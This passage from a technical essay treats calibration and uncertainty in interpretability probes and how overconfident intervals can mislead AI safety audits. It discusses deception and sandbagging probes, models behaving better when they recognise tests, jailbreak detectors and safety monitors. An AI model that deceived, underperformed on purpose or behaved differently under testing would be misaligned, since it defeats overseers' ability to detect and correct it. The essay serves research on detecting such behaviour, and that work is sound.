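Repeated training runs can reveal such peaks if some runs find A and others find B. But the share of runs that reach a peak depends on where the training algorithm starts and how it moves, so it doesn't measure the peak's posterior probability. For example, only half of the runs might reach a peak with 90% of the posterior probability.

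A better experiment can sometimes show which explanation is right. In the two-unit network, a researcher can force A to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units matches the network. But in a large network, researchers usually don't know which interventions would distinguish the explanations.

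### Guarantees that a circuit is stable

Some researchers try to prove that a circuit would stay the same if the data changed slightly. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs any circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the data. In the image experiments, each subset leaves out each example with a probability of 0.6. A component is kept only if it appears in the circuit more than 95% of the time, with a statistical allowance for the finite number of subsets.

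The guarantee follows from a simple argument. If someone changes r examples, the probability that a random subset contains none of them is dʳ, where d is the deletion probability. The method finds the same circuit in those subsets as before. In the worst case, the change removes the component from the circuit in all the others, which lowers its share of the votes by at most 1 − dʳ. If τ is the required share, the component still has a majority as long as

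τ − (1 − dʳ) ≥ 0.5

With τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, the original result keeps at least 55% of the votes when one example changes. With two changes the bound falls to 31%, so the guarantee no longer holds. Anani and colleagues obtained guarantees for up to 59 changes with larger data sets, but this requires deleting about 99% of the examples from each subset.

Removing the unstable components also improved the circuits. For a standard image classifier, the certified circuits were 95% accurate on average with 34% of the network's components, while the ordinary ones were 83% accurate with 70% of them. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges with no loss of accuracy.

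The guarantee covers only changes to the data set, not to the method or its settings. It also does not show that the circuit is the only explanation. In the two-unit network, if the method always broke ties in favour of A, every vote would go to A and the circuit would be certified, even though B works equally well.

### Adding the variation between runs

When a finding can be expressed as a single number, an auditor can combine the uncertainty within a fit with the variation between runs. Suppose the auditor trains an SAE, picks the feature that best predicts falsehood, and fits the one-weight probe to that feature's coefficient. The posterior for the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, which correctly describes the uncertainty from the limited number of labels. When the auditor retrains the SAE with new seeds and repeats the analysis, the estimated weight varies between runs with a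 standard deviation of 0.3.

If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10

The total standard deviation is therefore 0.316. A single fit's 95% interval extends only 0.196 either side of its estimate, or 0.62 total standard deviations. If the errors are Gaussian, the interval contains the value the auditor would get by averaging over all possible seeds, with unlimited labels, only about 46% of the time. To reach 95%, the interval would have to be 3.2 times as wide, extending 0.62 either side of the estimate.

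| Standard deviation between runs (0.1 within each fit) | Coverage of a single fit's 95% interval | Factor by which the interval should be wider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 46% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 5.1 |

The 0.1 and 0.3 are illustrative, and the right ratio depends on the method. A penalised logistic probe on fixed activations does not vary between seeds, so the first row applies to it. VICE's developers measured how often its dimensions recurred across 20 runs, but the posterior from each run did not include that variation.

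With only a few runs, the variation between them is hard to estimate. If five runs give a standard deviation of 0.3, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.18 to 0.86. The calculation also assumes that every run contains a comparable feature. If the feature is missing from three of nine SAEs, the auditor should report that separately, because an interval for the weight can't show it.

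### Errors that every run shares

Averaging several runs reduces the variation between them but not the errors they have in common. In the example, all the SAEs use the same labelled statements, so they share the error of 0.1 from the limited labels. With 100 runs, the variation between seeds contributes only 0.03 to the standard deviation of the average, but the labels still contribute 0.1. An interval calculated only from the disagreement between runs would extend about 0.06 either side of the average and cover the right value only about 43% of the time. This mistake is as serious here as the opposite one of relying on a single fit.

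A systematic error is worse, because averaging more runs narrows the interval around the wrong value. Suppose the statements have a flaw that raises every estimate by 0.5, perhaps because the false statements also tend to be unusual text. The wide interval from a single run, which includes both sources of variation, still contains the right value about 65% of the time. Averaging 100 runs shrinks the correct-looking interval to about 0.2 on either side of the estimate, and it then contains the right value only about 0.2% of the time.

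The ensemble that Izmailov and colleagues tested came closer to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's predictions than mean-field inference did, perhaps because its members could settle in different peaks of the posterior. But if all the members of an ensemble learn the same misleading pattern from the same data, they will agree, and the ensemble's uncertainty estimate will be too low.

Runs can share their random starting point by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains why another group had found closely matching features in neighbouring layers. Archetypal SAEs tie their features to examples in the data to make them more stable, but *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that the gain in stability came from using the same initial weights in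 every run. An auditor who relies on agreement between runs should therefore check which random choices differed.

### Comparing the result with random networks

One way to find a shared error is to repeat the analysis on a network that cannot have learned the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis appeared to find a response to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends running the same interpretability method on many copies of the network with random weights. If T is a measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy, the p-value is

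p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the real one) / (number of random networks + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four of them match or beat the real network, the p-value is 5/101, or just under 0.05.

The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did far better than random guessing at every layer of the trained network, but they were not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. A random network can preserve a lot of information about which words are in a sentence, and a probe can use that information even though the network has learned nothing.

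A third test checked whether Pythia 160M represents the locations of places. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained network's final layers explained clearly more than the random ones. The result still supports a learned map, but the relevant effect is the improvement over random layers, which was much smaller than the improvement over guessing.

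Stability across seeds can be a similar check for SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automated explanations could still score well. The check may not work for probes, because a probe can find the same pattern in a random network every time.

Comparing a network with random copies of itself tests whether it learned to represent a concept, which a credible interval for a probe's weights does not measure. A probe on a random BERT, which has learned nothing, could still have a perfectly calibrated posterior for its weights, with an interval well above zero, because the network's activations carry information about the labels. An auditor who fits a variational probe can run this test by fitting the same probe to 20 random copies of the network and comparing the estimated weights and accuracies. Twenty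 is the smallest number of copies that can give a p-value below 0.05, and only if the real network beats all of them.

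## Tests against labelled activations

When a concept has labels, researchers can compare a probe's predicted probabilities with those labels. Most interpretability work that does this uses probes with no variational posterior, so it shows how well probes in general are calibrated but not how accurate variational inference is.

### Reliability curves and calibration error

Suppose a falsehood probe gives each of 200 labelled statements one of four probabilities:

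| Stated probability of being false | Statements | Actually false | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

A reliability curve plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. A calibrated probe's curve follows the diagonal. This one lies above the diagonal at low probabilities and below it at high ones, so the probe is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of statements:

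(60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.15) / 200 = 0.105

Real probes give many different probabilities, so the researcher has to group them into bins, and the ECE depends on how this is done. Merging the two middle rows of the table lowers the ECE to 0.085, because their errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel. Small test sets tend to inflate the ECE. A perfectly calibrated probe tested on 200 statements, spread evenly over ten bins, would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance.

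If half the statements are false, a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, even though it cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper about language models that grade answers, therefore treats ECE as secondary. One of its main measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The probe's Brier score is 0.25, which shows that it is useless.

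Labels can also reveal that a posterior is too narrow, but only when the error is large enough to change the predictions. A Bayesian probe averages its predictions over the posterior, and a wide posterior pulls the average towards 0.5. If a statement's score has a posterior mean of 2 and a correct variance of 4, the averaged probability is about 0.78. A variational posterior with a tenth of that variance would give 0.87, and about 130 labelled statements with this score would usually be enough to detect the error. If the correct variance is only 0.2, the same tenfold error changes the probability from 0.873 to 0.880, and detecting it would take about 16,000 statements. So a probe can pass a reliability test even though its intervals are about three times too narrow.

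### Bayesian probes that are not variational

In *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) designed a probe that distinguishes uncertainty due to too few examples from uncertainty due to a fuzzy concept. About 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and showing them more olives would not resolve the disagreement, because the concept of fruit is fuzzy. But someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and hears that it is a "blicket" may be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is also a blicket because they have seen only one example.

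A Gaussian process probe has a distribution over classifiers, which gives each input a distribution of possible label probabilities. If these probabilities cluster around 0.5, the concept is fuzzy. If they are spread out, or pile up at both 0 and 1, the probe lacks information. Wang and colleagues use "episteme", the negative entropy of this distribution, to measure how much information the probe has. They measure fuzziness with "alea", the average entropy of the label once its probability is known. In their olive example, the probe gave "fruit" a probability of 57% with an episteme of 2.3, and "blicket" a probability of 91% with an episteme of only 0.49. The percentages alone would make the blicket answer look better supported, although the probe had less information about it.

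The method approximates the posterior without variational inference. It starts from a Beta distribution for each label probability, rewrites this using two gamma variables, and replaces each gamma variable with a log-normal variable of the same mean and variance. The logarithms are then Gaussian, so the posterior has an exact formula and can be computed without an optimiser.

The user has to choose how much each label counts. With the settings Wang and colleagues used in their main tests, a single positive label raises the mean of the underlying Beta distribution from 50% to 98%. If the label counted a fifth as much, the mean would rise only to 92%. A reliability curve could show which setting is better calibrated.

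Wang and colleagues instead tested whether the probe could recover a known amount of fuzziness. They used pictures of coloured shapes and randomly flipped some positive labels, so that the true probability of a positive label was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The probe's estimates correlated with these values much better than those of an ensemble of 100 linear probes trained on resampled data. But estimates can correlate with the true values and still be badly calibrated. Estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for example, would correlate perfectly and be far too low. A plot of the cases with a true probability of 0.5 is more informative. It shows that the probe's estimates centred on 0.5 where episteme was high, while the ensemble's were often close to 0 or 1. The probe also did about as well as standard methods at telling real images from random noise, though noise is much easier to recognise than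 something like an unusual kind of lie.

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, put error intervals on a different kind of finding. A concept explanation estimates how important concepts such as "wing" are to a classifier's predictions. Their method, U-ACE, uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how strongly each concept appears in an image. It then checks how well the classifier's own activations can reproduce those scores. If the CLIP score corresponds to an angle θ and the mismatch to an angle α, the concept's activation is

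cos θ cos α ± sin θ sin α

With θ = 60° and α = 20°, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.77. If the classifier barely represents the concept and α is 60°, the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.

U-ACE then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's outputs from the concept activations, with a prior that pulls the weights of uncertain concepts towards zero. The posterior over these weights is a Gaussian with an exact formula, so this method is not variational either. Piratla and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with one relevant concept, an ordinary linear fit becomes exponentially less likely to rank that concept first as the number of irrelevant concepts grows. They also prove that U-ACE gives the irrelevant concepts no importance in this setting.

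This is a good reason to prefer U-ACE's estimates, but it does not test the coverage of its intervals. The posterior's width depends partly on an assumed noise level in the classifier's outputs, which actually have no noise. Piratla and colleagues tuned that level because doing so gave better explanations. There are also no labels for a concept's true importance, except in networks that researchers have built to use known concepts.

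*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* fits regressions between language-model layers, which also have exact Gaussian posteriors, and uses them to predict whether a model has answered a multiple-choice question correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own probability for its chosen answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.124, while the Bayesian versions ranged from 0.025 to 0.043.

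The posteriors probably contribute little to the method's good calibration. The method produces its stated probability with a final logistic regression, trained on features from the earlier regressions and labels for whether the answers were right. This last step gave an ECE of 0.029 when it used raw activations instead, and as low as 0.024 when it used simple Gaussian densities with no posterior over weights.

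### A variational probe on satellite images

Harrison and colleagues tested variational last layers against labels, as did Schmaltz. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) did the same for a variational Gaussian process probe in *Beyond Accuracy*. They froze 16 image networks and trained probes to classify satellite and aerial photographs, then added simulated cloud, blur or sensor noise to the test images. The variational probe approximates its posterior by maximising the ELBO to fit a Gaussian over the function's values at a small set of points. With several classes, ECE compares the probability of the predicted class with how often that prediction is right.

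On clear images, the variational probe had an ECE of about 0.108, three times the 0.036 of an ordinary linear probe. Under heavy cloud, its ECE was roughly half the linear probe's, at similar accuracy. This improvement is weak evidence that the variational probe recognises unusual images. Average accuracy across the linear probes fell from 84% on clear images to 15% under the heaviest cloud, so nearly any method that lowered confidence would have reduced ECE there. A probe that was less confident about every image would also be worse calibrated on clear images and better calibrated under heavy cloud.

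The worse calibration on clear images resembles the excess variance that Odgers and colleagues predict for familiar inputs. But Lehmann and colleagues did not compare the probe with an exact posterior, so the cause could also be the prior or the model. They had to change the kernel, which determines the kinds of function the probe can fit, and tune other settings to get stable fits.

### Calibration of safety probes

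McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, plotted reliability curves for probes with a direct safety use. The probes use the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to estimate whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning it could lead to significant harm. McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes conventionally, with no posterior, on about 8,000 synthetic messages and tested them on six other data sets, which included medical reports and social media posts about mental health. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and human reviewers agreed with it 87% of the time.

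The best designs ranked conversations well, with an average AUROC above 0.9, but their calibration varied a lot between data sets. Most of the calibration curves lay above the diagonal, which means the probes tended to underestimate the probability that a conversation was high-stakes, the more dangerous error for a monitor. For example, among conversations that a probe gave a probability of 0.6, GPT-4o typically labelled more than 60% as high-stakes.

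The curves were worst for the mental health posts and for a set of doctor-patient conversations. The result for the conversations may be mostly chance, since that set had only 86 test examples. With ten equal bins, each would contain about nine conversations, and the observed frequency in a bin could easily be off by 0.17. The mental health set had 540 examples, and the probes also ranked them relatively poorly, so McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the probes had not robustly learned what "high-stakes" means there.

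The monitoring system is designed around this problem. It passes the conversations the probe is least sure about to a larger model, picking those with scores closest to the median instead of 0.5.

The test sets also differ from real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations, for which a probability near 0.5 might have been appropriate, and balanced the sets so that half the examples were high-stakes. Suppose that, in a balanced test, 80% of the conversations a probe rates 0.6 are high-stakes, so the rating is too low. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes and the distribution of scores within each group stays the same, only about 4% of those rated 0.6 would be high-stakes, and the same rating would be far too high.

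Recent tests of deception probes on new kinds of data have mostly measured how well the probes rank deceptive examples above honest ones. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other data sets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of an insider trading scenario, and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on the new data scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original probe had learned a direction that did not transfer. The paper does not report how accurate the probe's probabilities were.

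Perfect transfer can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography, science or history had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two subjects. But each subject had only 12 facts, and every lie came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. A reliability curve on the same data would look excellent for the same reason. Ying and colleagues, by contrast, found that a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of truth, so it usually ranked true and false statements the wrong way round.

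Two other 2026 papers show that the numbers themselves can transfer badly to new data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. For Llama-2, they set a linear probe's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. The probe flagged about 20% of harmless prompts from real users at the same threshold.

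*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) directly measured the calibration of a probe that estimates whether a video model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The expected calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an external benchmark. Accuracy on the benchmark was 14% at the original threshold and 87% at a threshold chosen for the new data. These accuracies add up to about 100%, as they would if the probe labelled nearly every case one way at the first threshold and the other way at the second. The improvement may therefore reflect how common each label was more than how well the probe told the cases apart.

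### Recalibrating with held-out labels

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant T before converting it to a probability. The researcher chooses T using labelled examples that the probe was not trained on. Unlike the temperature in Bayesian deep learning, T does not change the posterior's variances. In the table of 200 statements, a T of 2 changes the probe's probabilities from 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.25, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75, and lowers the ECE from 0.105 to 0.016.

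Dividing the score by T never moves a probability across 0.5, so it cannot correct a probe whose scores are all too high. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the score, which can correct this. Isotonic regression can fit any relationship in which the probability never falls as the score rises. But when a probe ranks statements in reverse, as in the example from Ying and colleagues, isotonic regression will give nearly every statement the same probability.

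Recalibration does not make a poor probe informative. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B's own answer probabilities from 0.258 to 0.013, lower than that of any recalibrated probe. But the AUROC of those probabilities was only 0.65, compared with up to 0.83 for the probes. Recalibration also corrects only the predicted probabilities, not a variational posterior's intervals for the weights.

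The larger problem is that the correction may not transfer to new data. Lehmann and colleagues fitted T on 400 clear images and applied it to cloudy ones. Under moderate cloud, the average ECE for networks trained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it.

Labels from the new setting only sometimes help. According to *Have I Seen Enough?*, they helped when the proportion of positive cases had changed and made accuracy slightly worse when it had not, and a user may not know which situation applies. Researchers can sometimes reweight the old labels instead. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that, when the inputs change, this works only if the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same and the old data cover the new.

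Other methods, such as conformal prediction, guarantee a limit on error rates instead of accurate probabilities. If a researcher has 99 harmless examples and sets an alarm threshold at the 95th lowest score, a new harmless example from the same source will trigger the alarm at most 5% of the time. The 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 examples. For any particular set, there is about a 45% chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 5%.

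Learn-then-test gives a stronger guarantee. The researcher lists candidate thresholds, runs a statistical test on each, and keeps only those with strong evidence from the labelled data that their error rates meet the targets. With a chosen level of confidence, such as 90%, all the thresholds kept meet the targets. If none passes, the method returns no threshold. This guarantee requires more data. To certify a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, the researcher needs at least 45 harmless examples, even if the threshold produces no false alarms on them.

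Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used learn-then-test on a model that controls a robot. Their probe, which is not variational, reads the model's activations and is meant to raise an alarm before the robot fails. They set targets for the false-alarm rate and the share of failures caught in time, and repeated the analysis 14 times, varying the held-out tasks or the random seed.

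On new attempts at familiar tasks, the method met both targets in every run where it returned a threshold. The guarantee does not cover unseen tasks, because they do not come from the same source as the calibration data. On them, the method met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the runs where it returned a threshold and the detection target in 57% to 90%, depending on the targets chosen.

A conformal threshold met the false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks. This is roughly what a guarantee that holds only on average allows, although Podolinsky and colleagues present it as a weakness. The difference from learn-then-test is more informative on unseen tasks, where the conformal threshold met the target in at most 21% of runs. The comparison somewhat favours learn-then-test, because that method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs for most targets, and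 those runs may have been the hardest. Even so, an auditor is better off with a method that sometimes returns no threshold than with one that always returns a threshold but often misses its target.

### Behaviours without reliable labels

Labels can show that a probe predicts a concept, but not that the network uses the concept, since even probes on random networks can do well. To find out whether the network relies on a direction, the researcher has to change or remove it and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Yoo and Skapars point out that they did not run this test on the directions that transferred best in their deception data.

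Trustworthy labels may not exist for the behaviours that auditors most want to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably carrying out a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. A model that lies because a prompt asked it to play a liar may only be following instructions. The same concern applies to the data in *Rift* and to the role-played scenarios on which Yoo and Skapars trained their probe. Some prompts also seem to change what the model treats as true, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere.

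Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem, such as taking labels from the model's written reasoning, training models to deceive on purpose, or detecting any statement that the model believes to be false. They think these are worth pursuing but probably not enough on their own, because with most of them researchers must still judge what the model believes or intends. Researchers can investigate individual cases by varying the prompt to see whether the model changes its account depending on what its audience knows. This is slow, and plotting a reliability curve takes hundreds of such cases.

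## What miscalibrated intervals do to a safety audit

The more an auditor's decision relies on a miscalibrated interval, the more that interval can harm a safety audit. Developers and outside reviewers described many other kinds of evidence in their 2025 and 2026 audit documents.

### The evidence in recent audits

The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, and Anthropic grades most of them in words. For example, it calls "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" "very unlikely". The term roughly means harmful aims that affect a model's behaviour in many situations and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons for this judgment: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the current models' training, and an alignment assessment of those models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*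 (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report, also put its conclusion in words, calling the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the misalignment argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A "low risk" result is weak evidence, however confidently the developer states it, if the method would probably give the same result when the risk was higher.

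Evidence from model internals has a clearer role in the agreements behind OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), under which four outside groups will work inside the company. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training runs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that make OpenAI's own researchers the primary audience, although Goodfire will also publish findings. An overconfident interval from this work could therefore affect a training run before anyone outside the company could check it.

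The other three groups will work mostly with different evidence. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing alignment tests, transcripts and raw chains of thought (the models' written reasoning).

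Neither Transluce's announcement nor the terms for Goodfire's work mention variational intervals, so basing a clearance on one is best treated as a possible use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies do not make standardised claims that others can verify. Basing a clearance on an interval would therefore have some appeal, because an auditor who states a risk of 2.3% has at least made a claim that simulations can test.

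### A clearance that looks safe

Suppose an auditor worries that a model recognises safety tests and behaves better during them. The auditor fits a variational probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt comes from a test. One of the probe's weights, which we can call the concept's strength, measures how strongly a chosen direction is related to testing. The auditor decides in advance to clear the model on this concern if the strength is confidently below 1.0.

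The estimated strength is 0.5, with a stated standard deviation of 0.25. The limit is two standard deviations above the estimate, so the stated risk that the strength exceeds it is 2.3%, and the auditor clears the model. But if the posterior correlation between this weight and another is 0.9, the mean-field approximation has understated the standard deviation, which should be 0.57. The limit is then only 0.88 standard deviations away, and the risk is 19%. The auditor can't detect this error from the estimate, which is 0.5 in both cases.

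Over 50 such clearances, the expected number of mistakes rises from about 1 to about 10. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 clearances are right falls from 32% to less than 1 in 30,000. An auditor who used the same prior and many of the same prompts each time would probably make correlated errors. The expected number would still be about 10, but the mistakes would tend to cluster, so a batch of correct clearances would be less reassuring than it seems.

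With the correct standard deviation, the auditor could clear the model at a risk of 2.3% only if the estimate was below −0.14. The auditor could instead collect more data, but if the prior is weak, reducing the standard deviation from 0.57 to 0.25 takes about 5.2 times as many labelled prompts. The mean-field approximation understates the variance, so its interval is about as narrow as one from that larger dataset would be.

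### When the interval is too wide

Variational intervals can also be too wide, as with mean-field scores for familiar inputs. Suppose the correct standard deviation is 0.25 but the method reports 0.57. An estimate of 0.5 then gets a reported risk of 19%, when the correct risk is 2.3%. If the auditor raises an alarm whenever the reported risk is above 10%, this is a false alarm. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

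Intervals that are too wide would often keep an auditor from clearing harmless concepts. Suppose a concept's true strength is zero and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.25. An auditor would clear it 98% of the time with correct intervals, but only 29% of the time with the wider ones. Out of 50 such concepts, about 36 would remain uncleared instead of 1.

Whether a narrow interval causes a miss or a false alarm depends on what the auditor has to show:

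| Auditor's rule | Interval too narrow | Interval too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the model if the strength is confidently below the limit | Clears some dangerous models | Leaves many safe models uncleared |
| Raise an alarm if the strength is confidently above the limit | Raises false alarms | Misses some dangerous models |

Widening an interval is not always cautious. If a developer has to act only when an auditor proves that a concept is present, wide intervals favour the developer. If the rule instead requires evidence that the concept is absent before release, wide intervals delay the release.

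### Why the two errors have different costs

An auditor who knows the risk p still has to decide how much risk to accept. If clearing a dangerous model costs M and holding back a safe one costs D, clearing has the lower expected cost when

p < D / (M + D)

Suppose holding back a safe model for a few weeks of extra investigation does 1 unit of harm, and clearing a dangerous one does 40. Clearing a model then minimizes expected harm only if the risk that it is dangerous is below 1/41, or about 2.4%. The stated risk of 2.3% is just below that cut-off.

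If the correct risk is 19%, clearing the model has an expected loss of 7.6 units, compared with 0.8 for holding it back. A narrow interval that leads the auditor to clear the model therefore adds 6.8 units of expected loss. A wide interval that leads the auditor to hold back a safe model adds at most 1 unit. The 40-unit loss for clearing an unsafe model is an assumption, and a serious accident might be far worse, but intervals that are too narrow are likely to do more harm than intervals that are too wide in any audit concerned with catastrophic harm.

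Auditors are also more likely to discover that an interval is too wide than that it is too narrow. An inconclusive result usually leads to more tests, which may reveal the error. After a model is cleared, people tend to stop looking, so an interval that is too narrow can go unnoticed for years if the dangerous behaviour is rare.

Wide intervals can also do harm less directly, though. If a method fails to clear 36 of 50 harmless concepts, auditors may start to ignore its warnings or relax the limit until most models pass. They could then miss more of the dangerous models than they would with accurate intervals.

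### Searching thousands of features

So far, the auditor has chosen one direction in advance. An auditor with an SAE is more likely to search the whole dictionary for features related to testing, deception or some other concern. Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 features, none of them related to the concern, and the auditor reports every feature whose 95% interval for its weight excludes zero. Even with accurate intervals and a weak prior, the auditor would report about 819 features by chance.

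A common repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the expected number of false findings at 0.05, the auditor requires each estimate to be 4.67 standard deviations from zero instead of 1.96. This works only if the standard deviations are right:

| Posterior correlation ignored by the mean-field approximation | Expected false findings with 95% intervals | Expected false findings after the Bonferroni correction |
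|---|---|---|
| 0 | 819 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1,470 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 6,440 | 690 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the mean-field approximation nearly doubles the number of false findings from 95% intervals, but it multiplies the number by 17 after correction for multiple comparisons. A strict threshold depends on the far tail of the distribution, where a small error in the standard deviation greatly changes the probability. A variance error that is tolerable for a single 95% interval can therefore be serious when the auditor searches a large dictionary. Methods that control the false discovery rate have the same weakness if they rely on the same standard deviations.

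The most striking feature in such a search can be pure chance. If 16,384 estimates vary around zero with a true standard deviation of 0.57, the largest would typically be about 2.3. If the stated standard deviation is 0.25, that estimate appears to be nine standard deviations above zero, and the feature looks certain to be real. It is actually four standard deviations above zero, which is not significant after a Bonferroni correction.

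In principle, an exact Bayesian analysis needs no separate correction. If the prior correctly reflects how many features have weights near zero, the true weight of every feature is a draw from its posterior, given the data. The data also determine which feature looks strongest, so singling that feature out does not change its posterior. But this argument requires an accurate posterior and a prior that correctly describes thousands of features, and both are hard to get.

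*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues) connects interpretability to the problem of testing many hypotheses in high-dimensional data. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) mentions one of the statistical tools for this problem, selective inference, which adjusts an interval for the search that produced it.

A simpler approach is to choose the features on one set of labelled prompts and estimate their weights again on another. The new estimates are free of selection bias because the auditor did not use the new prompts to choose the features. But their intervals can still be too narrow. Of the 690 false findings in the table's last row, about 270 would pass a second test with the same kind of 95% interval, compared with about 34 if those intervals were accurate.

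### What an overconfident number does to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. OpenAI says its outside assessments will complement its own safety cases, and Transluce will have access to safety case documentation. An interval could support one step in such an argument, such as the claim that a model does not change its behaviour during tests.

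The effect on the conclusion depends on how the steps combine. Suppose harm requires three things to go wrong: the model has the dangerous trait, monitoring fails to catch it, and people fail to stop the resulting damage. If the chances are 2.3%, 10% and 20%, each given the failures before it, the overall risk is their product, about 1 in 2,200. If the first chance is really 19%, the overall risk is about 1 in 260. An error in the first chance changes the overall risk by the same factor, however accurate the other two estimates are.

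When any one of several failures is enough to cause harm, the risks roughly add up. Suppose a deployment could fail in three ways, with stated risks of 2.3%, 5% and 6%. If the first risk is actually 19%, the total is about 30% rather than 13%, a smaller proportional change than before. But the developer may also work on the wrong problem, because the stated figures rank the largest risk as the smallest.

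Readers can also give a precise number too much weight. They may treat "somewhat unlikely" as a judgement to question, but 2.3% looks like a measurement. If auditors later quote the figure without its assumptions, a reviewer of the final argument may not realise that the number depends on a mean-field approximation.

### Would other evidence catch the mistake?

One might object that one bad interval matters little because audits rest on several independent lines of evidence. A review by METR (2026) provides some support for this. It examined Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options,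 and because it is known to be hard to get calibrated responses to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evaluations and the absence of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. But it added that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. An audit with fewer sources would not have had the better evidence that made up for the flawed survey.

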